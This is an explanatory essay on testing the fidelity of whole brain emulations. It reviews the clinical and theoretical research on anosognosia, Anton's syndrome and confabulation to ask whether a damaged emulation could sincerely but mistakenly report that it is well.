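# Anosognosia, confabulation and whether a damaged human brain emulation could sincerely report being well

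## What is a human brain emulation, and why ask it how it feels?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody knows whether it is possible. Popular writing calls the process "uploading", and philosophers have long argued about whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. If a human emulation were running and could talk, its makers would want to know whether the copy was accurate and whether it was suffering, and the obvious way to find out would be to ask it. But some people with brain damage sincerely deny that they are paralysed or blind, a condition that neurologists call anosognosia. An emulation damaged in the making might also sincerely report that it was well when it was not.

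### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) describes the aim of brain emulation as software with "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain", wording that Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) also starts from. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses causal structure to distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, by any means. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none.

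That last alternative assumes that the copy has working machinery for noticing what is missing. A brain needs such machinery to report a missing memory.

Making an emulation would take four steps. In the first, scanning, researchers fix the dead brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so any recording of its living activity has to be made beforehand. In the second, reconstruction, software traces every nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which.

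A map does not compute anything, so the third step is to turn it into a model, with equations for how each neuron and connection behaves. Some of the values these equations need have not been measured. An article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), illustrates this with the best-known model of a fruit fly's brain, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule: it accumulates current, leaks some, fires at a threshold and resets. The strength of a connection is based on the number of contacts between the two cells, and whether it excites or inhibits is based on another program's estimate of its chemistry. The thresholds and time constants are the same for all neurons because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

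Even so, when the modellers switch on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity after a few steps reaches the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. A real fly extends its proboscis when it meets a sweet drop. The modellers then tested the model's predictions in living flies by using light to activate the cells it had picked out, and only some of the predictions held.

The last step is to run the model in small time increments, preferably with a simulated or robotic body and surroundings it can sense and act on. Each of the four steps can introduce errors.

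### Where the work stands at the end of 2026

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete maps at the level of single synapses exist only for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly, with a map of the larval zebrafish in progress. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex. For humans, it is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and the researchers had fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in it. Images of a whole human brain at a similar resolution would take up two billion terabytes or more. Computing groups have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but these were hardware tests that used much simplified neurons and no real person's wiring.

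Since then, most of the news has been about flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced a fly brain emulation in a virtual body. It planned to emulate a mouse within two years and had a human as its long-term goal. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model that Eon released is based on Shiu's paper, and Eon had not published the new part, the link between brain and body. An open map of a male fly's whole central nervous system followed, with about 166,700 neurons by the count in Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), and hobbyists soon used it to play video games. Patrick Mineault reviewed the code he could find for these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat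 Saber one had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly "saw".

Emulating a human brain will probably take a few decades, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by someone who worked on the 2025 survey. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Both estimates come from inside the field, and an outsider may want to allow more time.

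Scanning, however thorough, also would not settle whether an emulation feels anything. Chomanski relays an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that if consciousness depends on the particular hardware of nerve cells, for instance on the way they pass information between electrical and chemical form, then a model at the level of whole cells may leave it out. Asking how an emulation feels assumes that this objection fails, or at least that it might.

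### Fidelity, and how one would test it

The web edition of the 2025 survey, *Research Report* (2025), lists minimum requirements for an emulation, including nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of their connections and a variety of cell types. Zanichelli and colleagues state that a model may meet such requirements and still be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on how well it matches a biological reference. An emulation could therefore be impaired, with errors in its scan, model or simulation that change how it thinks, feels or acts.

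*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives the fullest discussion of how to detect this. Linssen and Koene both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which focuses on moving minds off their biological substrate, and they assume emulation is feasible so that they can focus on the engineering. They define fidelity as how closely an emulation matches the person whose scan produced it, both in general human characteristics and in individual traits, skills and memories. They propose to measure it with a large battery of tests at two levels.

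At the lower level, one can compare the activity of the network, including how often neurons fire, how the intervals between their spikes are distributed, how strongly the firing of different cells correlates, whether particular patterns recur, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. Such tests reveal faults that would be hard to see from outside. For example, if the simulation's time steps are too long, neurons begin to fire in synchrony for no biological reason, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

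At the upper level, behaviour, Linssen and Koene borrow tests from clinical psychology. The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person a sequence of letters and asking them to respond whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Stroop test, the person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. They add mazes, card sorting, story retelling, typing or playing an instrument, questions about private memories, and aptitude tests in the person's own field. The emulation should match the original's performance rather than score highly, so if the original had dyslexia, a faithful emulation should have it too.

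Linssen and Koene list three ways of scoring such tests, which are observed behaviour (such as error rates), reaction times and self-report, and they give self-report no special treatment. In a maze or a memory test, the examiner knows the right answer. With a questionnaire about someone's inner life, the examiner often has nothing to check the answers against except the person who gave them. Linssen and Koene recognise that people may fake good or bad results, exaggerate or answer carelessly, sometimes without being aware of it, and they propose designing tests that measure inconsistency and exaggeration. This is a sensible way to deal with careless or lying subjects, but someone who honestly believes a mistaken account of themselves may show neither sign.

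We would probably have to rely on the emulation's own word more than the two-level scheme suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron of a living mammalian brain will stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and recordings from humans come only from patients in clinics and cover only tiny volumes. If that is still true when the first person's brain is imaged for emulation, there will be very few recordings of that person's brain activity. The network tests could then compare the emulation with a typical human brain, a standard that Linssen and Koene allow, but hardly with the original. This inference goes beyond what Linssen and Koene write, but if it is right, the evidence that the emulation is faithful to that particular person would have to come mainly from its behaviour and speech.

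They acknowledge that no canonical set of tests exists, that it is unclear which scores would count as adequate, and that nobody can yet tell what a record of spikes means. They conclude that even a comprehensive battery of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. They also expect uploading itself to change people, since personality, needs and goals could all shift when somebody leaves a biological body, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. The expected change also means that "I feel different" would be weak evidence of a fault, since a perfect copy might well say the same.

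### Flawed copies, and one that says it is well

Sandberg has warned for years that early emulations may be damaged. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that flawed scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of", and that it might be wrong to switch them off. In a 2014 paper quoted by BioEdge, he wrote that this could lead to large numbers of emulation "patients" who need resources but contribute nothing to improving the technology. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he said that an emulation might have rights and yet have an existence not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes.

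The last of these is the case of a patient who cannot speak, which is frightening, but at least everyone can tell that the patient is silent. When an emulation can speak, Sandberg, Linssen and Koene all expect what it says to be useful. Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation that "we can ask" whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. He expected the answers to provide philosophically relevant information, though not proof. Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulated person who asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which would be something like euthanasia.

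Chomanski comes closer to the difficulty when he reports a worry, drawn from Thomas Metzinger and others, that engineering errors could cause suffering on an enormous scale without the researchers knowing. He then sets the worry aside and assumes, for the sake of argument, that the suffering of emulations will be knowable to us.

Without that supposition, an emulation made from a faulty scan could speak fluently and, when asked how it is, sincerely but mistakenly say that it is well. Linssen and Koene do not discuss such a case. It differs from that of Sandberg's mute patient because nobody has any reason to look for a problem.

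A self-report is whatever a subject says about their own abilities, experiences or well-being. It is sincere if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is true. Affect is how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, such as the awfulness of a toothache or the ease of a warm bath. Well-being is how well things are going for someone overall. It includes affect and, on many accounts, health, abilities and having what one cares about. "I am well" is ambiguous because it can be a claim about any of these.

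### Two uses of the same words

Suppose that on its first morning the emulation says, "I'm fine. I feel like myself." An engineer will take this as evidence that the copy is faithful, while somebody responsible for the emulation's welfare will take it as evidence that it is not suffering. Either conclusion can be true without the other. A faithful copy of a woman with severe depression would be severely depressed, and her misery would be evidence that the copy was accurate, just as dyslexia would be in a copy of a dyslexic person. A man's emulation might have lost ten years of memories and still be quite content. Whether an emulation is suffering therefore has to be established separately from whether it is a faithful copy.

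The two uses also differ in what they can be checked against. Claims about fidelity can be compared with the original's test scores, letters and recordings, and with the memories of people who knew her, though this record may be incomplete. If the emulation claims to play the piano as well as ever, someone can test it with a keyboard. Affect has no comparable outside record, and had none when the brain was biological. Observers can watch a face or measure a pulse, but people ordinarily treat the sufferer's own word as the best evidence. An error about suffering, if such an error is possible, might therefore go unnoticed, even though an error about playing the piano would have a fair chance of being discovered.

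The consequences of error also differ. If people wrongly believe that the copy is faithful, they may have lost someone without noticing, and the same faulty procedure may be used on the next customer. If they wrongly believe that it is not suffering, the suffering continues, possibly for a very long time and in many copies. The exit that Linssen and Koene provide for doesn't help in that case, because the emulation has to ask for it.

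For either purpose, a report is useful only to the extent that the speaker would have said something different if the facts had been different. People usually assume this of healthy adults, and they are usually right to. An emulation that would say "I'm fine" whether or not it was fine gives no information by saying so, even if it is honest.

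## Why do some patients deny their own paralysis or blindness?

Patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia don't recognize that one side of their body is paralyzed. The condition usually follows a stroke, and it can persist even after a doctor has shown the patient that the arm does not move. In Anton's syndrome, another form of anosognosia, people who have lost the parts of the brain that handle vision don't recognize that they are blind.

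### At the bedside

Doctors can detect anosognosia for hemiplegia in a short conversation. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes how doctors at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx examined 29 patients, typically about a day after a stroke in the right half of the brain. That half controls the left side of the body, and none of the patients could lift their left arm. The examiner first asks, "Why are you in the hospital?", then whether the patient's left arm is weak and whether they can move it. Next the examiner holds up a hand at eye level, on the patient's right, and asks them to grab it with their left hand. After the arm does not move, the examiner asks, "Did you do it?"

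Nine of the 29 patients said they had grabbed the hand. Thirteen admitted that there had been no movement, and the other seven kept silent or said something irrelevant. When the examiners asked 24 of the patients to lift both arms, 12 claimed that the left one had gone up too. The examiners then pressed those who had claimed a movement, and two of the nine who said they had grabbed the hand withdrew the claim. One man said he had both seen and felt his arm move, and one woman said she had felt hers move but could not say whether that was today or yesterday. The examiners also questioned nine patients after the two-armed task, and six of them said their left hand was now in the same position as their right.

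Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but deny it. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes an 83-year-old man who came to hospital with slurred speech and trouble with his vision. His pupils reacted to light and his eyes moved normally, so his eyes and the nerves behind them were working. But he made no eye contact, did not blink when something came suddenly towards his face, and had lost vision in every quarter of his visual field. He told the doctors that he could see. A scan found fresh strokes in both occipital lobes, the region at the back of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes a woman of the same age in Northern Ireland who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave false descriptions of her surroundings. Doctors can miss the syndrome because,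 according to *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, a 2026 case report, the patient's unawareness hides how bad the blindness is.

In the 1890s, the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who did not notice that brain damage had made them blind or deaf. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word anosognosia, from the Greek for not knowing one's disease, in 1914. According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025), he had seen two patients with paralysed left sides who "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of their paralysis, and he wondered whether only damage to the right half of the brain could cause this unawareness.

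Neurologists still see anosognosia mostly after right-sided strokes, but this may be partly because they examine patients by interview, and left-sided strokes often damage language. In one test that avoids this problem, patients look at drawings of everyday tasks and mark on a scale how well they could do each one. A carer fills in the same scale, and the gap between the two ratings measures the patient's unawareness. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) report in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* that 40% of 33 patients with left-sided damage showed signs of anosognosia on this test.

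### How common it is, and how long it lasts

Most studies grade the condition with a scale that Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. The scale runs from 0 to 3 according to how much prompting a patient needs before acknowledging the paralysis, and researchers usually count scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia.

The best figures on the course of anosognosia come from *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Vocat, Staub and colleagues, 2010), which followed patients at two Swiss hospitals who had a right-sided stroke and a weak or paralysed left arm. The table shows numbers of patients, converted from the paper's percentages.

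| Score | When the patient acknowledges the deficit | About 3 days (50 patients) | About 1 week (44 patients) | 6 months (19 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In answer to a general question about their health | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| 1 | When asked about the arm | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | After the examiner demonstrates it | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Never | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Anosognosia was present in 32% of patients at three days, 18% at a week and 5% (one person) at six months. Some patients had regained their strength by then and no longer had any paralysis to deny, but the rates hardly changed when Vocat and colleagues excluded them. At Montefiore, 15 of the 22 patients re-examined within a week had come to acknowledge their paralysis.

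The condition may be even more common before the third day. When Vocat and colleagues asked patients to recall the onset of their stroke, only about a third could describe it adequately. Some played down a collapse that other people had witnessed, and one recalled, "I felt calm and everything was OK". These memories come from people with recent brain damage, so they are only suggestive.

Other estimates vary widely. Beccherle and colleagues give a range of 15% to 54% after right-sided strokes, while *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) puts the figure at 10% to 18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. Much of the spread comes from when and how researchers ask. A patient who never mentions a weak arm may be more worried about pain. Patients may also give the right answer and then a wrong one moments later, and some learn over repeated interviews what the doctor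 wants to hear.

### Conditions that look similar

Spatial neglect and anosognosia can each occur alone, although neurologists long thought that neglect explained anosognosia. A patient with neglect fails to attend to one side of space, usually the left after a right-sided stroke. *Spatial neglect*, a guide for clinicians, describes patients who may eat from one half of the plate or shave one half of the face. Such a patient might well not notice that the left arm is paralysed. An examiner can tell the two conditions apart by lifting the patient's left hand across to the right, where the patient does attend. According to Beccherle and colleagues, a patient with neglect alone will find the hand, recognise it and admit that it does not move, while a patient with anosognosia will still deny the paralysis. One of the Swiss patients had severe neglect but knew that he was weak, and another showed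 no neglect on four tests but claimed to move his paralysed arm normally.

Some patients deny that their paralysed arm belongs to them, a condition called somatoparaphrenia. It often accompanies anosognosia, but *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) describes five patients who disowned the limb without anosognosia for its paralysis.

Babinski also coined the term anosodiaphoria for the condition of patients who admit their deficit but do not seem to care about it. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a woman who said nothing of her arm until the doctor insisted. She then granted that it did not move well, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". Vocat and colleagues found some anosodiaphoria in 44% of their patients at three days and in 21% at six months, by which time anosognosia had almost gone. The two are correlated,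 but they are different failures, since a patient with anosodiaphoria reports the deficit truthfully.

General confusion is harder to rule out. A drowsy or disoriented person gives wrong answers about many things, and patients are often both drowsy and disoriented in the first days after a stroke. Vocat and colleagues excluded people with major confusion and still found that the more disoriented patients had worse anosognosia. But confusion alone doesn't seem to explain why these patients are usually wrong about only one thing.

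### Specific errors

The Swiss researchers asked patients to rate, before trying, how well they could drink from a glass or comb their hair with each hand. At three days, 69% overrated themselves on tasks that involved the left hand, and nobody did so for the right. Patients also guessed how many animals, or words beginning with M, they could name in a minute. These guesses were fairly normal and were unrelated to how strongly a patient denied the paralysis.

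Unawareness of one deficit is also a poor predictor of unawareness of another. Anthony Marcel and colleagues made this point in a large 2004 study, in which 12 of 42 patients were unaware of their weakness and 8 of 16 were unaware of their neglect, as Guido Gainotti recounts in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023). Vocat and colleagues likewise found no significant correlation between awareness of neglect and awareness of paralysis. A patient may complain of pain or poor eyesight while denying the paralysis, and some admit weakness in a leg but not in an arm.

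This selectivity matters to anyone who relies on self-report. People usually judge whether a witness is reliable by the answers they can check, and a patient who is right about her age, the date, her right hand and her headache would pass that test while still being wrong about her left arm.

### Whether they mean it

Experiments that V. S. Ramachandran published in 1995 suggest that patients with anosognosia are not knowingly concealing their paralysis out of pride or fear. According to an essay on Serendip Studio, he gave patients tasks that require two hands. A patient who was pretending should avoid such a task or find a way to do it with one hand, but patients with anosognosia attempted it as though both hands worked.

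Everyday behaviour often supports the same conclusion. One patient in the vestibular stimulation study could not understand why nobody was helping him to get up and walk. Ten of the 29 patients at Montefiore visibly strained to reach, leaning forward as people with a weak arm do when they try to use it. People with Anton's syndrome walk into furniture, and *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions that some put themselves in danger to prove they can see.

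Perhaps the hardest evidence to explain as pretence comes from a drawing task. When a healthy person draws straight lines with one hand while drawing circles with the other, the movements interfere and the lines become oval. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues (2012) asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand drew nothing, but Beccherle and colleagues report that the good hand's lines became oval. The patients probably didn't know about this effect, and faking it is even less likely. Their brains were apparently still preparing the movement they claimed to be making.

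Other patients deny the paralysis but stay in bed or refuse to leave the wheelchair, as if they had registered it in some way. So the safest conclusion is that the denial is sincere in the sense that these patients believe what they say when they say it.

### A comparison that no longer signals an error

Losing sensation in a paralysed limb cannot be enough to make patients deny the paralysis. Babinski suspected this cause, above all the loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's body parts are. But eight of the Swiss patients had the worst possible score for proprioception and told the doctors about their paralysis straight away. Conversely, one patient with anosognosia could still feel most of the small movements the examiner made at his joints.

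Later theories start from how a healthy brain keeps track of movement, as described in *Modulation of Motor Awareness*. When you reach for a cup, your brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel and look like. It then compares this prediction with the signals coming back from the arm. As long as the two roughly agree, you are mostly aware of the prediction. Only a mismatch draws your attention to what the arm is really doing. Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno found support for this in healthy people by disturbing the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse. The pulse clearly delayed a hand movement but had little effect on when people thought they had moved.

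This system can break in more than one place. Kenneth Heilman proposed in 1991 that the patients no longer form an intention to move the limb. Without an intention, the brain makes no prediction and so can't detect a mismatch, and the patient never learns of the paralysis. The evidence is thin. The chest muscles receive commands from both halves of the brain, so they should tighten when a person with one paralysed arm tries to move it. A team led by Michael Gold recorded from a single patient with anosognosia in 1994 and found no tightening. A year later, another team recorded normal muscle activity in another patient, who was imagining two-handed actions.

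Anna Berti and colleagues argued in 2005 that these patients still intend to move, but their brains fail to compare the predicted movement with what actually happens. They found that the lesions of patients with anosognosia involved the premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, and proposed that the same tissue helps to monitor them. On this view, a patient decides to lift the arm, the brain predicts that it will rise, no error signal arrives, and the patient experiences having lifted it. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010), in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, review the experiments on this idea and conclude that damage to the monitoring system leaves the patient with a false experience of movement. The ovals in Garbarini's drawing task fit this account well, since the paralyzed hand should disturb the other only if the brain is planning a movement for it.

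*The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with four patients who had anosognosia and four who were paralysed but aware of it. The experimenters put a lifelike rubber hand where the patient's left hand would be and either moved it or kept it still. They told the patient to move the hand, that the experimenter would move it, or that nothing would move. The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand in plain view had moved when they had intended to move it. Intention made no such difference to the aware patients. The sample was small, but the experiment changed the intention and little else, which a comparison of brain scans cannot do.

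The theory does not fully explain the results from Montefiore. If a false feeling of movement were the basis of the disorder, most patients should consistently claim to have moved. Only about a third did so in the one-handed task. Of ten who claimed a movement and repeated the task on another day, six gave a different answer. Four of the 15 patients who had come to admit their paralysis still claimed movements that had not happened. A failed comparison could explain why a patient says "I moved it just now", but not why he says he can climb stairs, or why he doesn't change his mind when a doctor tells him he is paralysed and he sees his limp arm.

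### A loss that the patient has to discover

In 1990, David Levine argued that losing a function does not automatically produce a feeling of loss. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody sees a hole there. Similarly, a person with a paralysed, numb arm has to discover the paralysis by noticing, for example, that a cup they tried to pick up has not moved, and working out why. If the stroke has also impaired attention, memory or reasoning, the patient may never make that discovery. The theory applies equally to blindness, since a person without a working visual cortex does not see blackness and has to infer the loss of sight from stumbling and bumping into things.

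It predicts that deficits should add up, and they did in the Swiss study. At three days, anosognosia was present in 14 of the 18 patients with both severe neglect and severe loss of proprioception, 8 of the 16 with only one of these, and 2 of the 14 with neither. Loss of proprioception was the best predictor of how severe the anosognosia was at that point, but by the end of the first week neglect and disorientation were the best predictors. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing signal delays the discovery at first and poor thinking delays it later.

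But on Levine's account, patients should learn when somebody points out the evidence, and the most striking patients do not. Babinski already knew of people with anosognosia whose minds were otherwise fairly clear. So Anne Aimola Davies, Martin Davies and Max Coltheart proposed two factors in 2005, an approach that Davies and Coltheart had also applied to delusions. The first factor is whatever keeps the patient from experiencing the paralysis, such as numbness, neglect or a failed comparison, and it can differ from patient to patient. The second is a failure to reject a belief despite evidence against it, in this case the old and reasonable belief that one's arm works. A patient with only the first factor will be puzzled for a while and then work out the truth, like the eight Swiss patients who lacked proprioception but did not have anosognosia.

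The 2004 study by Marcel and colleagues gives this some support. Before trying a task, patients overestimated what they could do, apparently judging by their abilities before the stroke. After failing, those with left-sided damage usually corrected their estimates, but those with right-sided damage corrected theirs too little. After the first days, the Swiss patients learned little from failure. A week after the stroke, 52% overrated their performance before attempting a task, 53% just after it and 55% 15 minutes later.

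Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, approach anosognosia as a failure of this kind, in which patients do not update their beliefs about what they can do as they should. Noticing that an arm failed to rise a moment ago is a separate step from concluding that one can no longer raise it. The second factor can look like a restatement of the problem, because saying that patients do not revise the belief only describes what the doctors saw. It needs a mechanism that is compatible with the disorder's selectivity, since the same patients revise other beliefs well enough.

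### Patients who would rather not know

In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn proposed a psychological explanation: some people protect themselves from the catastrophe of paralysis by not taking it in. This defence is unconscious, so a patient who denies being paralysed could be quite sincere. Weinstein and Kahn interviewed relatives and, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, found that patients with anosognosia had more often coped by denial before they fell ill.

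One later case fits the idea. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) told a man with anosognosia that an injection would paralyse his left arm for a few minutes. The syringe held only salt water. He then reported that the arm was not moving and "seemed to want to do nothing". When they tried the same trick on his right arm, he was not fooled. Perhaps he could admit the paralysis once he had a harmless reason for it, though a single case can be interpreted in several ways.

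Vocat and colleagues list the main objections to the idea that denial is a psychological defence. Paralysis caused by damage to nerves outside the brain is just as catastrophic, yet it almost never leads to anosognosia. A motive to deny paralysis should not apply to only one limb. Stimulating the balance organs can briefly stop the denial, which is hard to reconcile with a psychological defence. Three studies after Weinstein and Kahn looked for a typical personality and did not find one, and in the Swiss sample, patients' ratings of their own optimism and mood were not significantly related to anosognosia.

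Emotion may still play a part. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative feelings in 11 patients with anosognosia and 10 aware controls, mostly by praising or criticizing their performance on a task. Only the negative feelings improved the patients' awareness of their paralysis. This gives little support to Weinstein and Kahn, because if the denial existed to keep distress away, added distress might be expected to strengthen it. The result fits better with the idea that the patients lack an emotional signal that something is wrong, and that the criticism briefly supplied one.

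### Several networks at once

For decades researchers looked for the place in the brain where damage causes anosognosia. Different teams found different places, chiefly the premotor cortex and the insula, a fold of cortex that processes signals from the body. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) instead examined which connections in the brain strokes had cut. The study used scans of 174 stroke patients with a paralysed left arm, of whom 95 had anosognosia and 79 were fully aware of their paralysis. Software estimated which long-distance fibres pass through each lesion, based on its location.

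Anosognosia was associated with damage to three systems: the premotor loop, which prepares and monitors movements; the limbic system, which deals with emotion and memory and is active when people think about themselves; and the ventral attention network, which picks out events that matter. Damage to one system alone could not fully explain the disorder. The results were more than 150 times as probable under a statistical model that included the cut nerve fibres and damaged areas as under one limited to clinical and personal measures such as age, lesion size and neglect.

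Pacella and colleagues suggest that the premotor damage keeps patients from noticing a failed movement, while the other damage keeps the failure from seeming important and from changing what they believe about themselves. The study therefore suggests plausible mechanisms for both factors that Davies and her co-authors proposed. But this interpretation relies on other research into the three systems, and the scans alone cannot confirm it. Most of the scans were CT images, which show damage in less detail than MRI, and software estimated which fibres were cut without measuring them in each patient. All the patients had right-sided strokes. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar indirect method on another group and also found that several networks were involved.

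Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital extended the approach to Anton's syndrome. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they mapped the connections of 267 lesions that had caused blindness or weakness, in patients who were aware of the deficit and patients who weren't. Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness each had a separate network, but they also shared one. According to Neuroscience News, the shared network converged on the hippocampus and the precuneus, both important for memory. The researchers propose that recognising a deficit involves comparing how things are with memories of how they used to be. If they are right, each sense or skill has some monitoring of its own, which would explain why unawareness can be selective, but all of them depend on this comparison.

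In 2025 Beccherle and colleagues described a general agreement that anosognosia for hemiplegia is multifaceted and results from damage to a complex network. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, from the same year, attributed impaired self-awareness to both faulty perception and a broader breakdown of self-monitoring. *The neurological implications of metacognition* still treats the failed comparison as central and allows that emotion may modify it. Gainotti's *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, from February 2026, still treats the side of the lesion and the role of emotion as problems for discussion.

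The evidence favours a combined explanation. Patients lack a signal that would normally alert them to the loss, for any of several reasons, and they also fail to correct the old belief that they can move or see by other means. The comparison theory best explains one way the signal goes missing, and it has the strongest experimental support. Patients' behaviour provides good evidence that they fail to correct the belief, but nobody has yet shown in detail how this failure happens.

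### Losing a function and losing the means of noticing

Apart from motivated denial, all these theories assume that the processes that produce movement or sight are different from those that detect when either has failed. Damage to only the first kind leaves a person paralysed or blind but aware of it, as most such patients are. The second kind can also fail alone. Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, compare anosognosia with motor neglect, in which people who are not paralysed behave as though they were.

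A single stroke often causes both kinds of damage, because one blocked artery can cut off blood to a large region of the brain. In the Swiss study, patients with larger lesions had more severe anosognosia a week after the stroke, though the link was weaker and not significant at three days.

The two injuries occasionally occur years apart. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a 57-year-old man whose first strokes, in both occipital lobes, had left him able to perceive only light. He did not deny then that his sight was poor. Five years later, another stroke in the same region suddenly took his vision in both eyes, and he developed Anton's syndrome.

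## How can a false account be fluent and sincere?

Some of the stroke patients at Montefiore not only denied their paralysis but described a movement that had not happened. The woman in Northern Ireland with Anton's syndrome described surroundings she could not see. Neurologists call such a false statement a confabulation when the speaker does not mean to deceive, and usually the speaker believes it. Most of what they know about confabulation comes from patients who have lost memory rather than movement or sight.

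One such patient, whom *Stranger than Fiction* calls Henry, had frontal lobe damage. He correctly said that he was married and had four children, but when someone asked how long he had been married, he said four months. It had been 30 years. He was then asked how he could have four children after four months, which might have made a liar back down. He replied that they were adopted, which was also untrue. Psychologists call the four months a primary confabulation and the adoption story, which Henry produced to defend it, a secondary one.

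### What counts as confabulation

An older definition, which Schnider (2003) quotes, limits confabulation to false memories in someone who is fully awake and has amnesia from brain damage. On that definition, a patient with a good memory who claims to have just lifted a paralysed arm is not confabulating. In 2005 the philosopher William Hirstein proposed a much broader definition, on which a person confabulates when they confidently make a claim they believe, and the claim is ill-grounded in a way they don't recognise but should. A claim is ill-grounded if whatever produced it is not a reliable guide to the truth. Hirstein's definition covers false memories, claims to move a paralysed arm, and some of the explanations healthy people give for their own behaviour.

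The broad definition does not require the claim to be false. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues for dropping that requirement for memory too, because a confabulation can happen to be accurate. Suppose a man with amnesia remembers nothing of this morning and says he had toast, because he usually does. He may well be right, but he would have said the same if the hospital had served porridge. Listeners tend to notice only the confabulations that turn out false, so the medical literature probably omits many that were true by luck.

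Confabulating differs from lying because a liar believes one thing and says another. It differs from guessing because people who guess know it and will usually admit it if pressed. Delusion is harder to distinguish from confabulation, since a person with a delusion also sincerely believes something and defends it against the evidence. A delusion is usually a settled belief, whereas a confabulation is an account, often given in reply to a question, that may change with the next telling. The distinction blurs when patients hold on to a false account for weeks and act on it.

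### Invented answers and invented appointments

In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished confabulations that patients seemed to produce out of embarrassment from dreamlike ones that arose on their own. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that Michael Kopelman later revised the terminology. Since his 1987 paper, researchers have mostly distinguished provoked confabulations, which a question or memory test draws out, from spontaneous ones, which come without prompting. Kopelman compared how patients with Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder common in alcoholism), patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people recalled a story, testing the healthy people after a long delay. He suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation may require frontal damage as well as amnesia.

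Evidence suggests that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders, rather than more and less severe forms of the same one. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with amnesia. They counted a patient as a spontaneous confabulator if the patient had ever acted on a confabulation, and they measured provoked confabulation by the number of wrong words a patient added when recalling a list. Patients could have either problem without the other.

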